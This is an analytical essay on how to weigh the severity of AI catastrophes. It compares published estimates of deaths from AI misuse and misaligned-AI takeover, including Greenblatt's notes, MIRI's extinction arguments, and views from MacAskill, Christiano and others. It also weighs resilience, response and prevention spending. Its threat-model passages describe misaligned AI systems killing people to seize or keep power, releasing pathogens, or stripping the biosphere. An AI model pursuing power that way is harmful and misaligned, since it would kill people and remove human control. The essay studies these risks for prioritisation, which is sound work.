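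These percentages are hard to convert into numbers of deaths. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The financial threshold is less than 1% of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. This top category also has no upper limit, so it doesn't distinguish 1 million deaths from 8 billion. The 24 risks overlap heavily, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge for some of them, so the panel's answers shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent. Doing so would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years.

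Nobody appears to have published a distribution of death tolls for an AI-aided attack on a power grid, water supply or hospital network. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that real incidents of misuse have already occurred, whereas the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. It describes the likelihood of such catastrophes as uncertain and their triggers as unclear.

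### Failed attempts to gain power

An AI system could kill many people in a failed attempt to gain power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he thinks this is more likely if there are many rogue systems, because at least one of them might benefit from mass deaths, for instance in a pandemic. His estimate of deaths from a takeover includes deaths from failed attempts that precede it, but he gives no figure for attempts that never lead to a takeover.

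Nobody else appears to have published such a figure either. The closest is the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities from Saeri and colleagues, but it also covers misuse and accidents and can include outcomes in which nobody dies.

A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, suggested that the first AI system to try to eradicate humanity may lack the means to do it. Such a system might still be able to release a pathogen or disrupt food supplies, and the death toll would depend on how much damage it did before people regained control.

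If people are still in control after an AI takeover attempt, humanity has survived and can still shape the future, an ability it would lose in a successful takeover even if everyone lived. Reducing the death toll of a failed attempt therefore saves lives that still have the long-term value discussed earlier, provided that no later attempt succeeds.

### Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover

Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes estimate that if misaligned AI systems took over, an expected 50% or so of living people would die, and extinction would be about 25% likely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He counts people as dead if AI systems changed them into extremely different people without their consent. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years, but counts people who agreed to have their minds copied into computers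 as survivors.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The first is the takeover itself, which could kill people if mass killing helped AI systems seize or keep power. Less powerful systems would have more reason to kill, because they would otherwise be less sure of winning. But killing fewer people might help them keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody.

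Industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product. AI systems that built factories and power plants extremely fast might boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and materials. He expects this to kill everyone if the systems have no motive to keep humans alive.

AI systems might also actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so the systems could acquire odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because a system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans alive today.

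| Cause | Chance of mass deaths | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover itself | – | 5%* | 25%* |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active motives to kill | 8% | 4% | – |

(Figures marked with an asterisk assume that industrial expansion has not caused extinction.)

The chances of mass deaths include the chances of extinction. The expected death toll from industrial expansion is 30% of people. About 15 percentage points of that come from extinction, 7 from cases where most people die but some survive, and 7 from cases where fewer die.

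Greenblatt combines the causes as follows:

1. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If the causes were independent, the total would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22%.
2. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die, which adds 0.75 × 35%, or about 26 percentage points.
3. Expected deaths are therefore about 25% + 26%, or roughly half of humanity.

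About half of the expected deaths come from takeovers that leave survivors. In an earlier comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt first put the chance that more than 99% of people die in a takeover at 50%, then revised it to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half die. His revised estimates imply about a 20% chance that between 50% and 99% die, roughly the same as the chance that more than 99% do.

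### When a small motive would be enough

Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion depends on how little time and how few resources AI systems would need to spare people. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually control. Keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth.

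An AI system that cared about humans only slightly could therefore decide that saving them was worth the price. It might have picked up this concern in training. It might also expect others to reward it, such as aliens it met later, or distant agents with whom it could cooperate only by predicting what they would do. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. That gives

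0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, or roughly 70%,

for the chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. He also gives a 30% chance that AI systems care much more, at least a thousandth as much as they care about everything else. This lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AI systems might not want a rapid expansion at all, which reduces the risk a little further.

He gives several reasons why a small motive might fail:

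- An impatient AI system might value an immediate start so highly that even a month's delay was too expensive.
- AI systems competing with each other might be unable to agree to slow down, so that any system that spared humans would lose a large part of its share.
- An AI system might simply never get round to it, much as people and organisations neglect cheap things that matter to them only slightly.

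A slight preference for human survival would also do little to prevent deaths from the takeover itself. It wouldn't stop an AI system from killing a billion people if that noticeably improved the system's chance of winning, and it wouldn't overcome an active wish to kill. A system with this preference might keep people alive in shelters while it destroyed the rest of the living world.

The 85% is the most disputed number in the calculation. One reader of the notes gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would care even a little, because training that made them care about actual people would probably also have prevented a takeover. If that chance were 12%, a small motive would save people from industrial expansion only about 10% of the time, and mass deaths would be likely even without the other causes.

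MacAskill is more optimistic about survival. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, he gave the human species a more than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or higher, of surviving past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity. He argues that AI systems would give up little by sparing people, that they don't need to kill everyone to gain power, and that doing so deliberately would be wasteful. He also argues that people would be spared even if only a tiny fraction of the systems had one of the weak motives mentioned earlier.

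MacAskill's 80% is close to the 75% chance of survival in Greenblatt's notes. But billions of people could die even if the species survived, and MacAskill doesn't estimate how many would. His argument from resources shows that once AI systems were secure, they would give up little by sparing people. The argument is much weaker for the period when they were still fighting for control.

### The case that everyone would die

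Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in every field) with anything like present methods, we should expect extinction. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, calls extinction the "default outcome" and says that MIRI's research leaders put its probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. That figure is for extinction overall, so their estimate given a takeover would presumably be at least as high.

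MIRI gives three reasons why a misaligned superintelligence would wipe people out. People depend on air, sunlight, water and food, all of which contain matter or energy that it could use for something else. People could also threaten the superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. Finally, self-replicating machinery could make the planet uninhabitable within a few months through waste and heat, even if harming people was not one of the superintelligence's goals.

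Soares adds in his essay that leaving the Earth alone wouldn't be enough to keep people alive. If an AI system surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. He also thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever to make sure none of them built a rival AI.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky answers the argument that AI systems would spare people because doing so would take few resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects mercy only because it would take so little, but the argument for small motives is that AI systems would have some reason to spare people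 and that a weak reason would be enough.

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that people are willing to spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many goals, including protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in. He put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%, not 99%. He thought people would most likely die because AI systems were fighting one another and couldn't risk slowing down or leaving resources unused. Another commenter argued that an advanced civilisation could guard people with very little of its resources, even if it assigned several superintelligent police to every human.

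Yudkowsky and Soares make their strongest reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if an AI system cared a little about humans, its preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause agony, and an AI system that wanted to preserve humans might similarly edit them to suit its other goals. A system that wanted "free people getting what they want" could interpret this in many ways, most of them bad. It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or decide that worms were people too and build a paradise for them.

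This makes a happy outcome less likely, but it is a weaker argument that people would die, because in several of their examples people live on in a world they would hate. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, because Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with improved imitations of them.

These estimates rest on arguments and guesses, not measurements. MIRI's figure comes from theoretical arguments about goals and power, Greenblatt's from his own guesses at each step, and MacAskill's from arithmetic about resources and guesses about motives. Christiano and Soares both said in their exchange that they hadn't thought about the question much, because they considered a takeover terrible whether or not it killed everyone.

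### Two peaks

A death toll of 35% or 50% can be a sensible average without being a likely outcome. In another comment on Hutchinson's post, Linch found tolls below 5% or above 95% more plausible than anything like 35%, even in a very violent takeover. In the Metaculus forecasts cited earlier, an AI disaster that kills more than 95% of people is likewise three times as likely as one that kills 10% to 95%.

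One critic of Greenblatt's notes has put numbers on this view, for the outcome of superintelligence as a whole:

- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

The critic calculates that expected deaths given a takeover are about 89%. A simple calculation gives the same figure if the middle and worst groups are both takeovers and the middle group's average death toll is 50%: (29 + 4) / 37 = 89%.

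Part of the argument is that people would resist desperately if the oceans began to heat up. Either they would win early or the AI systems would exterminate them to end the threat. A system that cared enough to avoid killing people on purpose, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident, would need an oddly precise level of concern.

Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians until an enemy defeats it. Separately, the critic argues that few combinations of an AI system's capabilities and intentions would lead it to kill around half of humanity, and compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. The critic also doubts that a rogue AI system would reason carefully enough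 to notice how little it would lose by sparing people, because present systems often misbehave in erratic ways.

The argument about defences is persuasive for a superintelligence that can act everywhere at once, but less so for weaker systems, which would have to use methods more like those of past wars and epidemics. Such events often have intermediate death tolls, as the Black Death did and a famine after a nuclear war might. If AI systems took power by such means and then felt secure, they might have little reason to kill the survivors.

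### How much room this leaves

How much good reducing severity could do depends on how many expected deaths come from catastrophes that leave survivors. In a world of 8 billion people, Greenblatt's estimate implies about 2 billion expected deaths from such takeovers. The critic's figures imply about 860 million, if the middle group averages a 50% death toll. On MIRI's view, the number is close to zero. It could also be low on MacAskill's view, if most takeovers that didn't cause extinction killed hardly anyone.

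Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, borrowing Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI, and some preparation would halve every death toll short of extinction. That preparation would save about 100 million lives in expectation on Greenblatt's estimate and 43 million on the critic's. The critic's figure is nearly as high as the 50 million lives saved by the earlier programme that halved a toll of 2 billion. A two-peaked distribution of death tolls therefore reduces the benefit of preparation but doesn't eliminate it, because even a small chance of a middling toll involves billions of people.

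Reducing the death toll through preparation would be harder if an AI catastrophe is likely to kill either very few people or everyone. When AI systems can kill everyone once defences fail, slightly more food or medicine will rarely change the result. Preparation would matter mainly if it kept defences from failing, as a robust power grid or a fast response to a pathogen might, and it would then save nearly everyone. If middling tolls are common, as Greenblatt expects, each improvement in food, medicine or shelter saves some additional lives. He doubts, though, that moderate disagreements about the toll should change what people do.

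Misuse and failed takeover attempts allow more gradual gains, because most of their likely death tolls would leave nearly everyone alive. But estimates of expected deaths are far lower for misuse than for takeover. A 10% chance this century of a takeover that killed half of humanity would mean about 4 million expected deaths a year, nearly 300 times Righetti's estimate of 14,000 for misuse. That estimate covers only lone attackers who use a virus, so the total for misuse must be higher. Nobody has estimated the deaths from failed takeover attempts.

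## What the weighting changes in AI risk work

The two hypothetical programmes described earlier cost the same, and which is better depends on how severity is measured. Programme A lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. Programme B halves the death toll of 2 billion in a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening.

| Measure | Programme A | Programme B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
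| Expected deaths | Saves 800,000 lives | Saves 50 million lives | B, by 62.5 to 1 |
| Chance that at least 10% of people die | Falls by 0.01 percentage points | Stays the same | A |
| Logarithm of population | 0.0014 | 0.0077 | B, by about 5.4 to 1 |
| Long-term value | Preserves 0.01% | Preserves 5% of x | B, if x is above 0.2% |

Here x is the share of the future's value that halving the toll would preserve if the catastrophe happens. The logarithmic row treats extinction as a fall to 5,000 survivors. A cost-benefit analysis that put the same price on every life would give the same ratio as expected deaths.

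Real choices in AI risk work are messier, and the measure of severity affects some of them much more than others.

### Prevention, response or resilience

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, whether it kills everyone directly or leaves survivors who never recover and eventually die out. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through every layer, so

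p = c × g × e

where p is the probability of extinction, c is the probability of a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%. Then p is 0.1%, and halving any of the three lowers it to 0.05%. A cut of 5 percentage points would halve the risk of extinction if made to c, but eliminate it if made to e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three probabilities people can halve most often. The cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out, so a funder with a large budget will usually do best by funding all three.

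Sometimes work on one layer can do little to reduce the risk. A large asteroid would do global damage at once, which puts g close to 100%, so it makes more sense to scan for asteroids, deflect them and secure food supplies.

AI-assisted pandemics and misaligned AI agents differ in a similar way. A pandemic grows step by step, which gives people many chances to contain it, and to kill everyone it would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' AI example, an agent suddenly improves, becomes powerful, and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Such an agent could anticipate how people planned to survive, so e might be close to 100%. If so, money spent on refuges would do more good against pandemics than against AI agents, and money spent on reducing the risk from AI agents should go to prevention and early response.

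Equal proportional cuts to the three probabilities are no longer equally valuable once deaths short of extinction count. If a contained catastrophe kills 10 million people, a global one that humanity survives kills 2 billion, and extinction kills 8 billion, the same probabilities give 46.8 million expected deaths.

| Probability halved | New risk of extinction | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
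| c (prevention) | 0.05% | 23.4 million |
| g (response) | 0.05% | 22.9 million |
| e (resilience) | 0.05% | 3.0 million |

Halving e saves far fewer lives because most global catastrophes in this example kill 2 billion people each without causing extinction, and halving e does not prevent those deaths. Grilo made the same objection in general terms. He agreed that equal proportional cuts reduce extinction risk equally, but thought that for someone who also counted smaller catastrophes, prevention might deserve the most money and resilience the least. He derived this ordering from his power-law model, but the example above gives the same ordering without one.

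The three-layer model also omits the direct benefit of a programme like B, which makes a global catastrophe less deadly but leaves it global. The model doesn't count the 50 million lives that B saves, so B helps only if the lower death toll reduces e. If c × g is 5%, B would have to reduce e by 0.2 percentage points to match A, which is the break-even figure from the first table.

A lower toll could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction in one way. A global catastrophe can weaken humanity's defences, so that two in quick succession cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the small-scale example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the airport where they crashed, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes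 for taxiing and take-off.

A model that covers only extinction leaves out much of what longtermists fear from AI. If AI systems took over and kept some people alive, the resilience layer would count as having worked in that model, even though humanity had lost control of its future. Resilience to a takeover would have to include the ability to regain control.

### Misalignment or misuse

Work on misaligned AI competes for money and people with work on misuse, such as defences against AI-assisted pandemics. Hutchinson argues that a focus on extinction favours work on misalignment, because people who misuse AI usually have reasons to keep others alive. But she also lists AI-enabled biological risks among the ways everyone could plausibly die. In a comment on her post, Tobias Häberli described a new biodefence fellowship at his organisation, Pivotal, as more exclusively focused on avoiding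 extinction than most AI safety projects.

Counting expected deaths doesn't automatically favour work on misuse. On the figures given earlier, a 10% chance this century of a takeover that killed half of humanity means 4 million expected deaths a year, compared with about 14,000 from lone attackers who use AI to start an epidemic. Halving the danger from lone attackers would save about 7,000 lives a year, as would lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to about 9.98%.

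Pandemic defences have advantages that narrow this gap. Early detection, vaccines and protective equipment also work against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and pathogens released by a rogue AI system. People also know roughly how to build these defences, but nobody knows how much a given sum spent on alignment would lower the chance of takeover.

On a threshold measure, whether a pandemic counts depends on how many people it kills. A lone attack that killed 10 million people, about 0.1% of humanity, would not count under a 10% threshold, although it would far exceed the legal thresholds in California and New York. But the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity was 80 times as likely as one that caused extinction. Someone who trusts those forecasts and uses the 10% threshold will see a much larger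 problem than someone who counts only extinction.

Measuring severity by the logarithm of population instead of by expected deaths favours work on misalignment. The switch barely changes how much a loss of a few million people counts, but it makes extinction count about 14 times as much. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction and kills half of humanity in expectation, the switch makes it count at least seven times as much as before, relative to a lone attack that kills a few million.

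Long-term value also favours work on misalignment over work on pandemics, but how strongly is disputed. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, so a longtermist who accepts his estimates could easily choose pandemics if progress there were cheaper. To make the same choice, a longtermist who accepts the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens would need to believe that pandemics with survivors do a lot of lasting damage.

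### General resilience or AI safety

Some preparations would help after many kinds of disaster, including those unrelated to AI. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares one of these, resilient foods, with work on AGI safety. Resilient foods are ones that people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

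The study measures both kinds of work by the share of humanity's long-term value that each dollar preserves. Because the inputs are very uncertain, a computer draws a value for each from a range, combines them, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. Denkenberger and colleagues ran two versions, one using Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers, and the other using Sandberg's estimates. The main averages were as follows.

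| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US-Russia nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term value the war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term value the food shortfall would destroy | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss that preparation would prevent, war / shortfall | 30% / 30% | 20% / 30% |
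| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the averages for nuclear war suggests that preparation would preserve about 1.5% of long-term value in the survey version and 0.5% in Sandberg's. If the war happened, even Sandberg's figures imply that preparation would preserve 1.4% (20% of 7%), seven times the share that programme B needs to match A.

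The two versions differ much more on food shortfalls, which might follow a regional nuclear war or bad weather on several continents. The same multiplication gives 2.3% in the survey version and 0.006% in Sandberg's. Nearly all of the difference comes from their estimates of how much lasting harm a moderate disaster would do, which differ by a factor of more than 400. Someone who thinks such disasters have almost no effect on the long-term future should use a figure closer to Sandberg's.

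On the AI side, the study assumed an existential risk of about 5%, a community of around 500 safety researchers, and an average cost of $6 million for each additional researcher's career. It also assumed that doubling all the work on AGI safety would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, with a range from 0.1% to 10%.

Averaged over the first $100 million, resilient foods were more cost-effective than AGI safety with 92% confidence in the survey version and 97% in Sandberg's. For the last dollar of that sum, confidence was 84% and 93%. The average benefit per dollar was 20 times as high as for AGI safety in the survey version and 10 times as high in Sandberg's. Denkenberger and colleagues trust the percentages more, because a wide spread of possible values can distort a ratio of averages. Resilient foods also did better at saving people alive today. Preparing for 10% food shortfalls would cost $0.20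 to $400 per life saved in expectation, compared with $16 to $12,000 for AGI safety.

Part of the advantage comes from neglect. When the study appeared, less than $1 million had been spent directly on preparing resilient foods for catastrophes, so the most useful work had not yet been funded. Efforts to prevent nuclear war, by contrast, already received billions of dollars a year.

The study received mixed reviews. Reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, quotes Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst and one of three experts who evaluated it for The Unjournal. Bates doubted he would ever again read a paper of such potential importance to global priorities, but thought it premature to move money away from AI risk on the strength of this paper alone. His detailed objections appear on The Unjournal's evaluation page for *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global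 Catastrophes*:

- The study compares resilient foods only with AGI safety and not with doing nothing, so resilient foods could look good merely because the case for AGI safety is poor.
- It applies no discount rate to costs or benefits, which is very unusual in economics.
- It assumes that about $86 million of research could prevent roughly 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, which Bates called "prima facie absurd". The model also seems to assume that food distribution would survive the war.
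- Sandberg's version is effectively a survey of one person, who is also a co-author.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it. They called discounting a valuable subject for future work and said they had wanted to attract money to resilient foods, not take it from AGI safety. The survey also has problems, some of which they had pointed out themselves. Only 8 of the 32 researchers they contacted responded, and two of those had co-written the study.

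The result also depends on when AGI arrives. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that AGI would make resilient foods useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If AGI arrived in ten years, the average advantage of resilient foods would fall from 20 to about 10 in the survey version and from 10 to about 1.3 in Sandberg's. Replacing the study's 5% risk from AI with Ord's 10% would lower these to about 5 and 0.7. Someone who accepts both assumptions and otherwise shares Sandberg's views should therefore slightly prefer AGI safety.

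The comparison is closer for disasters that shut down electricity and industry, which could include an AI-aided attack on power grids. A companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, reports 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparation would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. The same researchers still thought AGI safety was the more important problem and should get more money overall. A small, neglected field can be the best use of the next few million dollars without deserving the largest share of total funding.

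### Extinction or concentration of power

A small group could use AI to take permanent control without killing many people. Preventing this would avert almost no expected deaths but could preserve a great deal of long-term value. The shift Hutchinson described in May 2026 therefore makes sense only for people who measure severity by something other than deaths.

Hutchinson thinks several changes in the world justify part of the shift. AI systems understand vague requests better than many people expected ten years ago, and when they misbehave, people can often tell what they were aiming for, as when a system cheats to complete a task. More people now work on alignment, so each additional person may add less. AI progress has been continuous and fairly fast, which could give a few people enough time to plan how to control superintelligence but governments too little time to adapt. She also thinks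 the US federal government has been unusually hostile to safety-focused AI laws and has shown less respect for the separation of powers.

Hutchinson is less sure that longtermists changed their priorities for these reasons. The turnover of OpenAI's board made the ambitions of some people in the industry more vivid, and American politics became more divided. The coalition working on AI also grew to include many people who find extreme concentration of power more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise concentration of power. She is inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is deferring to the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

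Häberli agreed that priorities had shifted over the previous two years, but remembered more discussion of positive long-term visions a decade earlier. If he is right, longtermists may be partly returning to older concerns. Hutchinson had not noticed the same pattern.

In a survey, MacAskill asked 16 people to rank nine areas by where they would place a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Concentration of power and misaligned AI took the first two places. AI's effect on reasoning, coordination and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biorisk came fifth. The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. The question was also about where to put the next person, so the answers don't show which problem the respondents considered the most severe.

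The difference matters because MacAskill thinks AI safety gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour as concentration of power. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy all long-term value, while a takeover by a small group has a 5% chance and would destroy 60%. The expected loss is then 10% of long-term value from the AI takeover and 3% from the human one. But if doubling the resources in either field removed the same proportion of its risk, the next person would do 3 to 30 times as much good working on concentration of power as on AI safety. If only one in ten of these human regimes were permanent, and the rest did no lasting harm, that person would do 0.3 to 3 times as much good.

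Some people doubt that there is much of a choice to make. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked for votes on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to raise the value of futures in which "we" survive. Peter Wildeford replied that the two overlap, because much policy work on global catastrophes covers many threats besides extinction. Another participant, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable.

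Cotton-Barratt doubted that the question would guide action much, since a lot of work affects both the chance of extinction and the value of surviving futures. He also classed work on nearly all existential risk from AI as improving surviving futures. Tremlett had defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI systems after every human had died. William Kiely ignored that definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could therefore have voted on opposite sides because they used different definitions.

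The weighting matters little for work that reduces both dangers. Hutchinson's examples are pausing AI development, which would give the world more time to prepare, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Each danger can also make the other more likely. One reader of her post suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more control to AI to stay in power, which would make an AI takeover easier. The weighting matters more when work on one danger could worsen the other. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to seize power, but it could be very useful to a dictator.

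### Whether the death toll should change anyone's plans

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt writes that moderate disagreements about how deadly an AI takeover would be probably shouldn't change people's actions much. His examples are whether 25% or 90% of people would die in expectation, and whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Either way, humans would lose control, and the future would probably be much less good.

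This holds up well for people choosing which catastrophes to prevent. With a 10% chance of takeover this century, expected deaths are 2 million a year if a quarter of humanity would die and 7.2 million if nine-tenths would. Both figures are more than 100 times the estimate for lone attackers who use AI. Uncertainty about the death toll would change which problem came first only if the percentage reduction in risk from a dollar spent on lone attackers were between about 140 and 510 times that from a dollar spent on takeover. For someone who cares only about long-term value, the death toll matters even less, because nearly all of that value could be lost either way.

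The claim is much less convincing for work that would make a takeover less deadly. If a takeover would kill 90% of people in expectation and has a 90% chance of causing extinction, extinction accounts for virtually all the expected deaths, so preparation that helps only when some people survive can save almost nobody. If a takeover would kill 25% of people in expectation and has a 10% chance of causing extinction, takeovers that leave survivors account for the remaining 15% of people, or 1.2 billion expected deaths. Halving those deaths would save 60 million lives in expectation, given a 10% chance of takeover, which is slightly more than programme B saves. A funder deciding whether to pay for such preparation would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

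Greenblatt notes that some work could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, such as a pandemic started by a rogue AI system, without preventing AI takeover in the long run. People who judge catastrophes by the number of deaths have a clear reason to fund this work, but longtermists have a weaker one because a later attempt might still succeed.

### Side effects of making catastrophes less severe

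Protection can encourage people to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. A government that expected its population to survive a nuclear winter might keep more weapons. An AI company might release a dangerous model sooner if it trusted other people to limit the damage.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the size of this moral hazard from a case in which people learned that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. Research on nuclear winter raised the perceived death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Mikhail Gorbachev gave those studies as one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal, and nuclear arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Denkenberger and colleagues think this reduced the potential damage by only about 10%, because the marginal weapons had less populated targets. They divided that 10% by the roughly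 1,000% rise in perceived harm and concluded that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient foods. For nuclear war, they used an average of 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's, which gave more weight to the Soviet Union's bankruptcy as a reason for the cuts.

Dividing one percentage by another is misleading when the changes are this large. If every tenfold rise in the perceived toll reduces potential damage by 10%, halving the perceived toll would increase potential damage by about 3%. A programme that halved the toll would therefore reduce expected harm by about 48% instead of 50%. One case involving nuclear weapons is weak evidence about how AI companies would behave.

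A small increase in risk would barely reduce the number of lives saved, but it could wipe out the long-term benefit. Suppose that programme B made people slightly careless and raised the chance of its catastrophe from 5% to 5.2%. B would still save 48 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that the catastrophe would destroy 5.2% of long-term value if it killed 2 billion people and 5% if it killed 1 billion. The expected loss of long-term value would then be 0.26% with or without the programme. Longtermists therefore have more reason than others to check how a protective measure would change behaviour.

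Making disasters milder might also remove a warning, since a limited AI disaster could frighten governments into adopting safety measures before a worse one came. The nuclear case suggests that fear can change policy, but that warning came from research, not a disaster. As Beckstead noted, the 1918 influenza led to work on pandemics without preparing anyone for nuclear weapons. The runway collision shows that an earlier disaster can also weaken defences. These cases are too few and too mixed to support a general rule.

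Even a real warning effect might not outweigh the harm of the disaster that produced it. Suppose an AI disaster killed a million people and the reaction to it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, as programme A does. Counting only people alive today, the disaster would still do more harm than good, because the lower risk of extinction would save only 800,000 people in expectation. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the same reaction would save a trillion lives in expectation, and the disaster would seem to do far more good than harm.

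Many people would take that conclusion as a reason to distrust the calculation. A planner who counts the warning as a benefit has a reason to leave people unprotected so that their deaths will alarm everyone else, which treats the victims as a means to other people's safety. A similar issue arose in Tremlett's thread. John Salter said he expected the far future to be bad on average, and another participant asked why, on that view, people shouldn't work to make extinction more likely. Salter replied that doing so would be hard without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing.

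People can accept this objection and still learn from a disaster they tried to prevent. A forecaster can reasonably predict that an accident would lead to new safety laws without thinking it right to withhold protection to get them. Near misses, safety tests and public incident reports can give a warning without any victims, as the research on nuclear winter did. A catastrophe that killed 1 billion people instead of 2 billion would still be alarming enough to prompt whatever action fear can produce.

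### How funders state their aim

Beckstead's 2015 post for GiveWell described the Open Philanthropy Project's focus on both extinction and lesser catastrophes. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and according to a note above the post, some of its content may be outdated.

By 2024 Open Philanthropy was using a different formula. In a passage Grilo quotes, it said it tended to judge grants on global catastrophic risks by something like how much they reduce "the chance of a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people", and grants in global health and wellbeing by something like the increase in healthy years of life or wellbeing.

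Programme B would score zero on a literal reading of the test for catastrophic risks, because it does not change the chance of the catastrophe. It would score very well on years of healthy life. But Open Philanthropy also said that its health team gave more weight to evidence and track records, and preparations for an unprecedented disaster have neither. Both teams could therefore pass over work to reduce severity, although the words "something like" leave room for judgement.

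Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has put more emphasis on the size of a disaster. Grilo quotes its report *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, in which Christian Ruhl compared a terrorist attack that killed 100,000 people with an all-out nuclear war that killed 1 billion. Ruhl wrote that preventing the war would be 10,000 times more effective if all else were equal, but added that all else is not equal and that much depends on whether anyone can manage escalation. Grilo objected that the comparison also leaves out probability. If the war were 10,000 times less likely than the attack, the two would have the same expected deaths.
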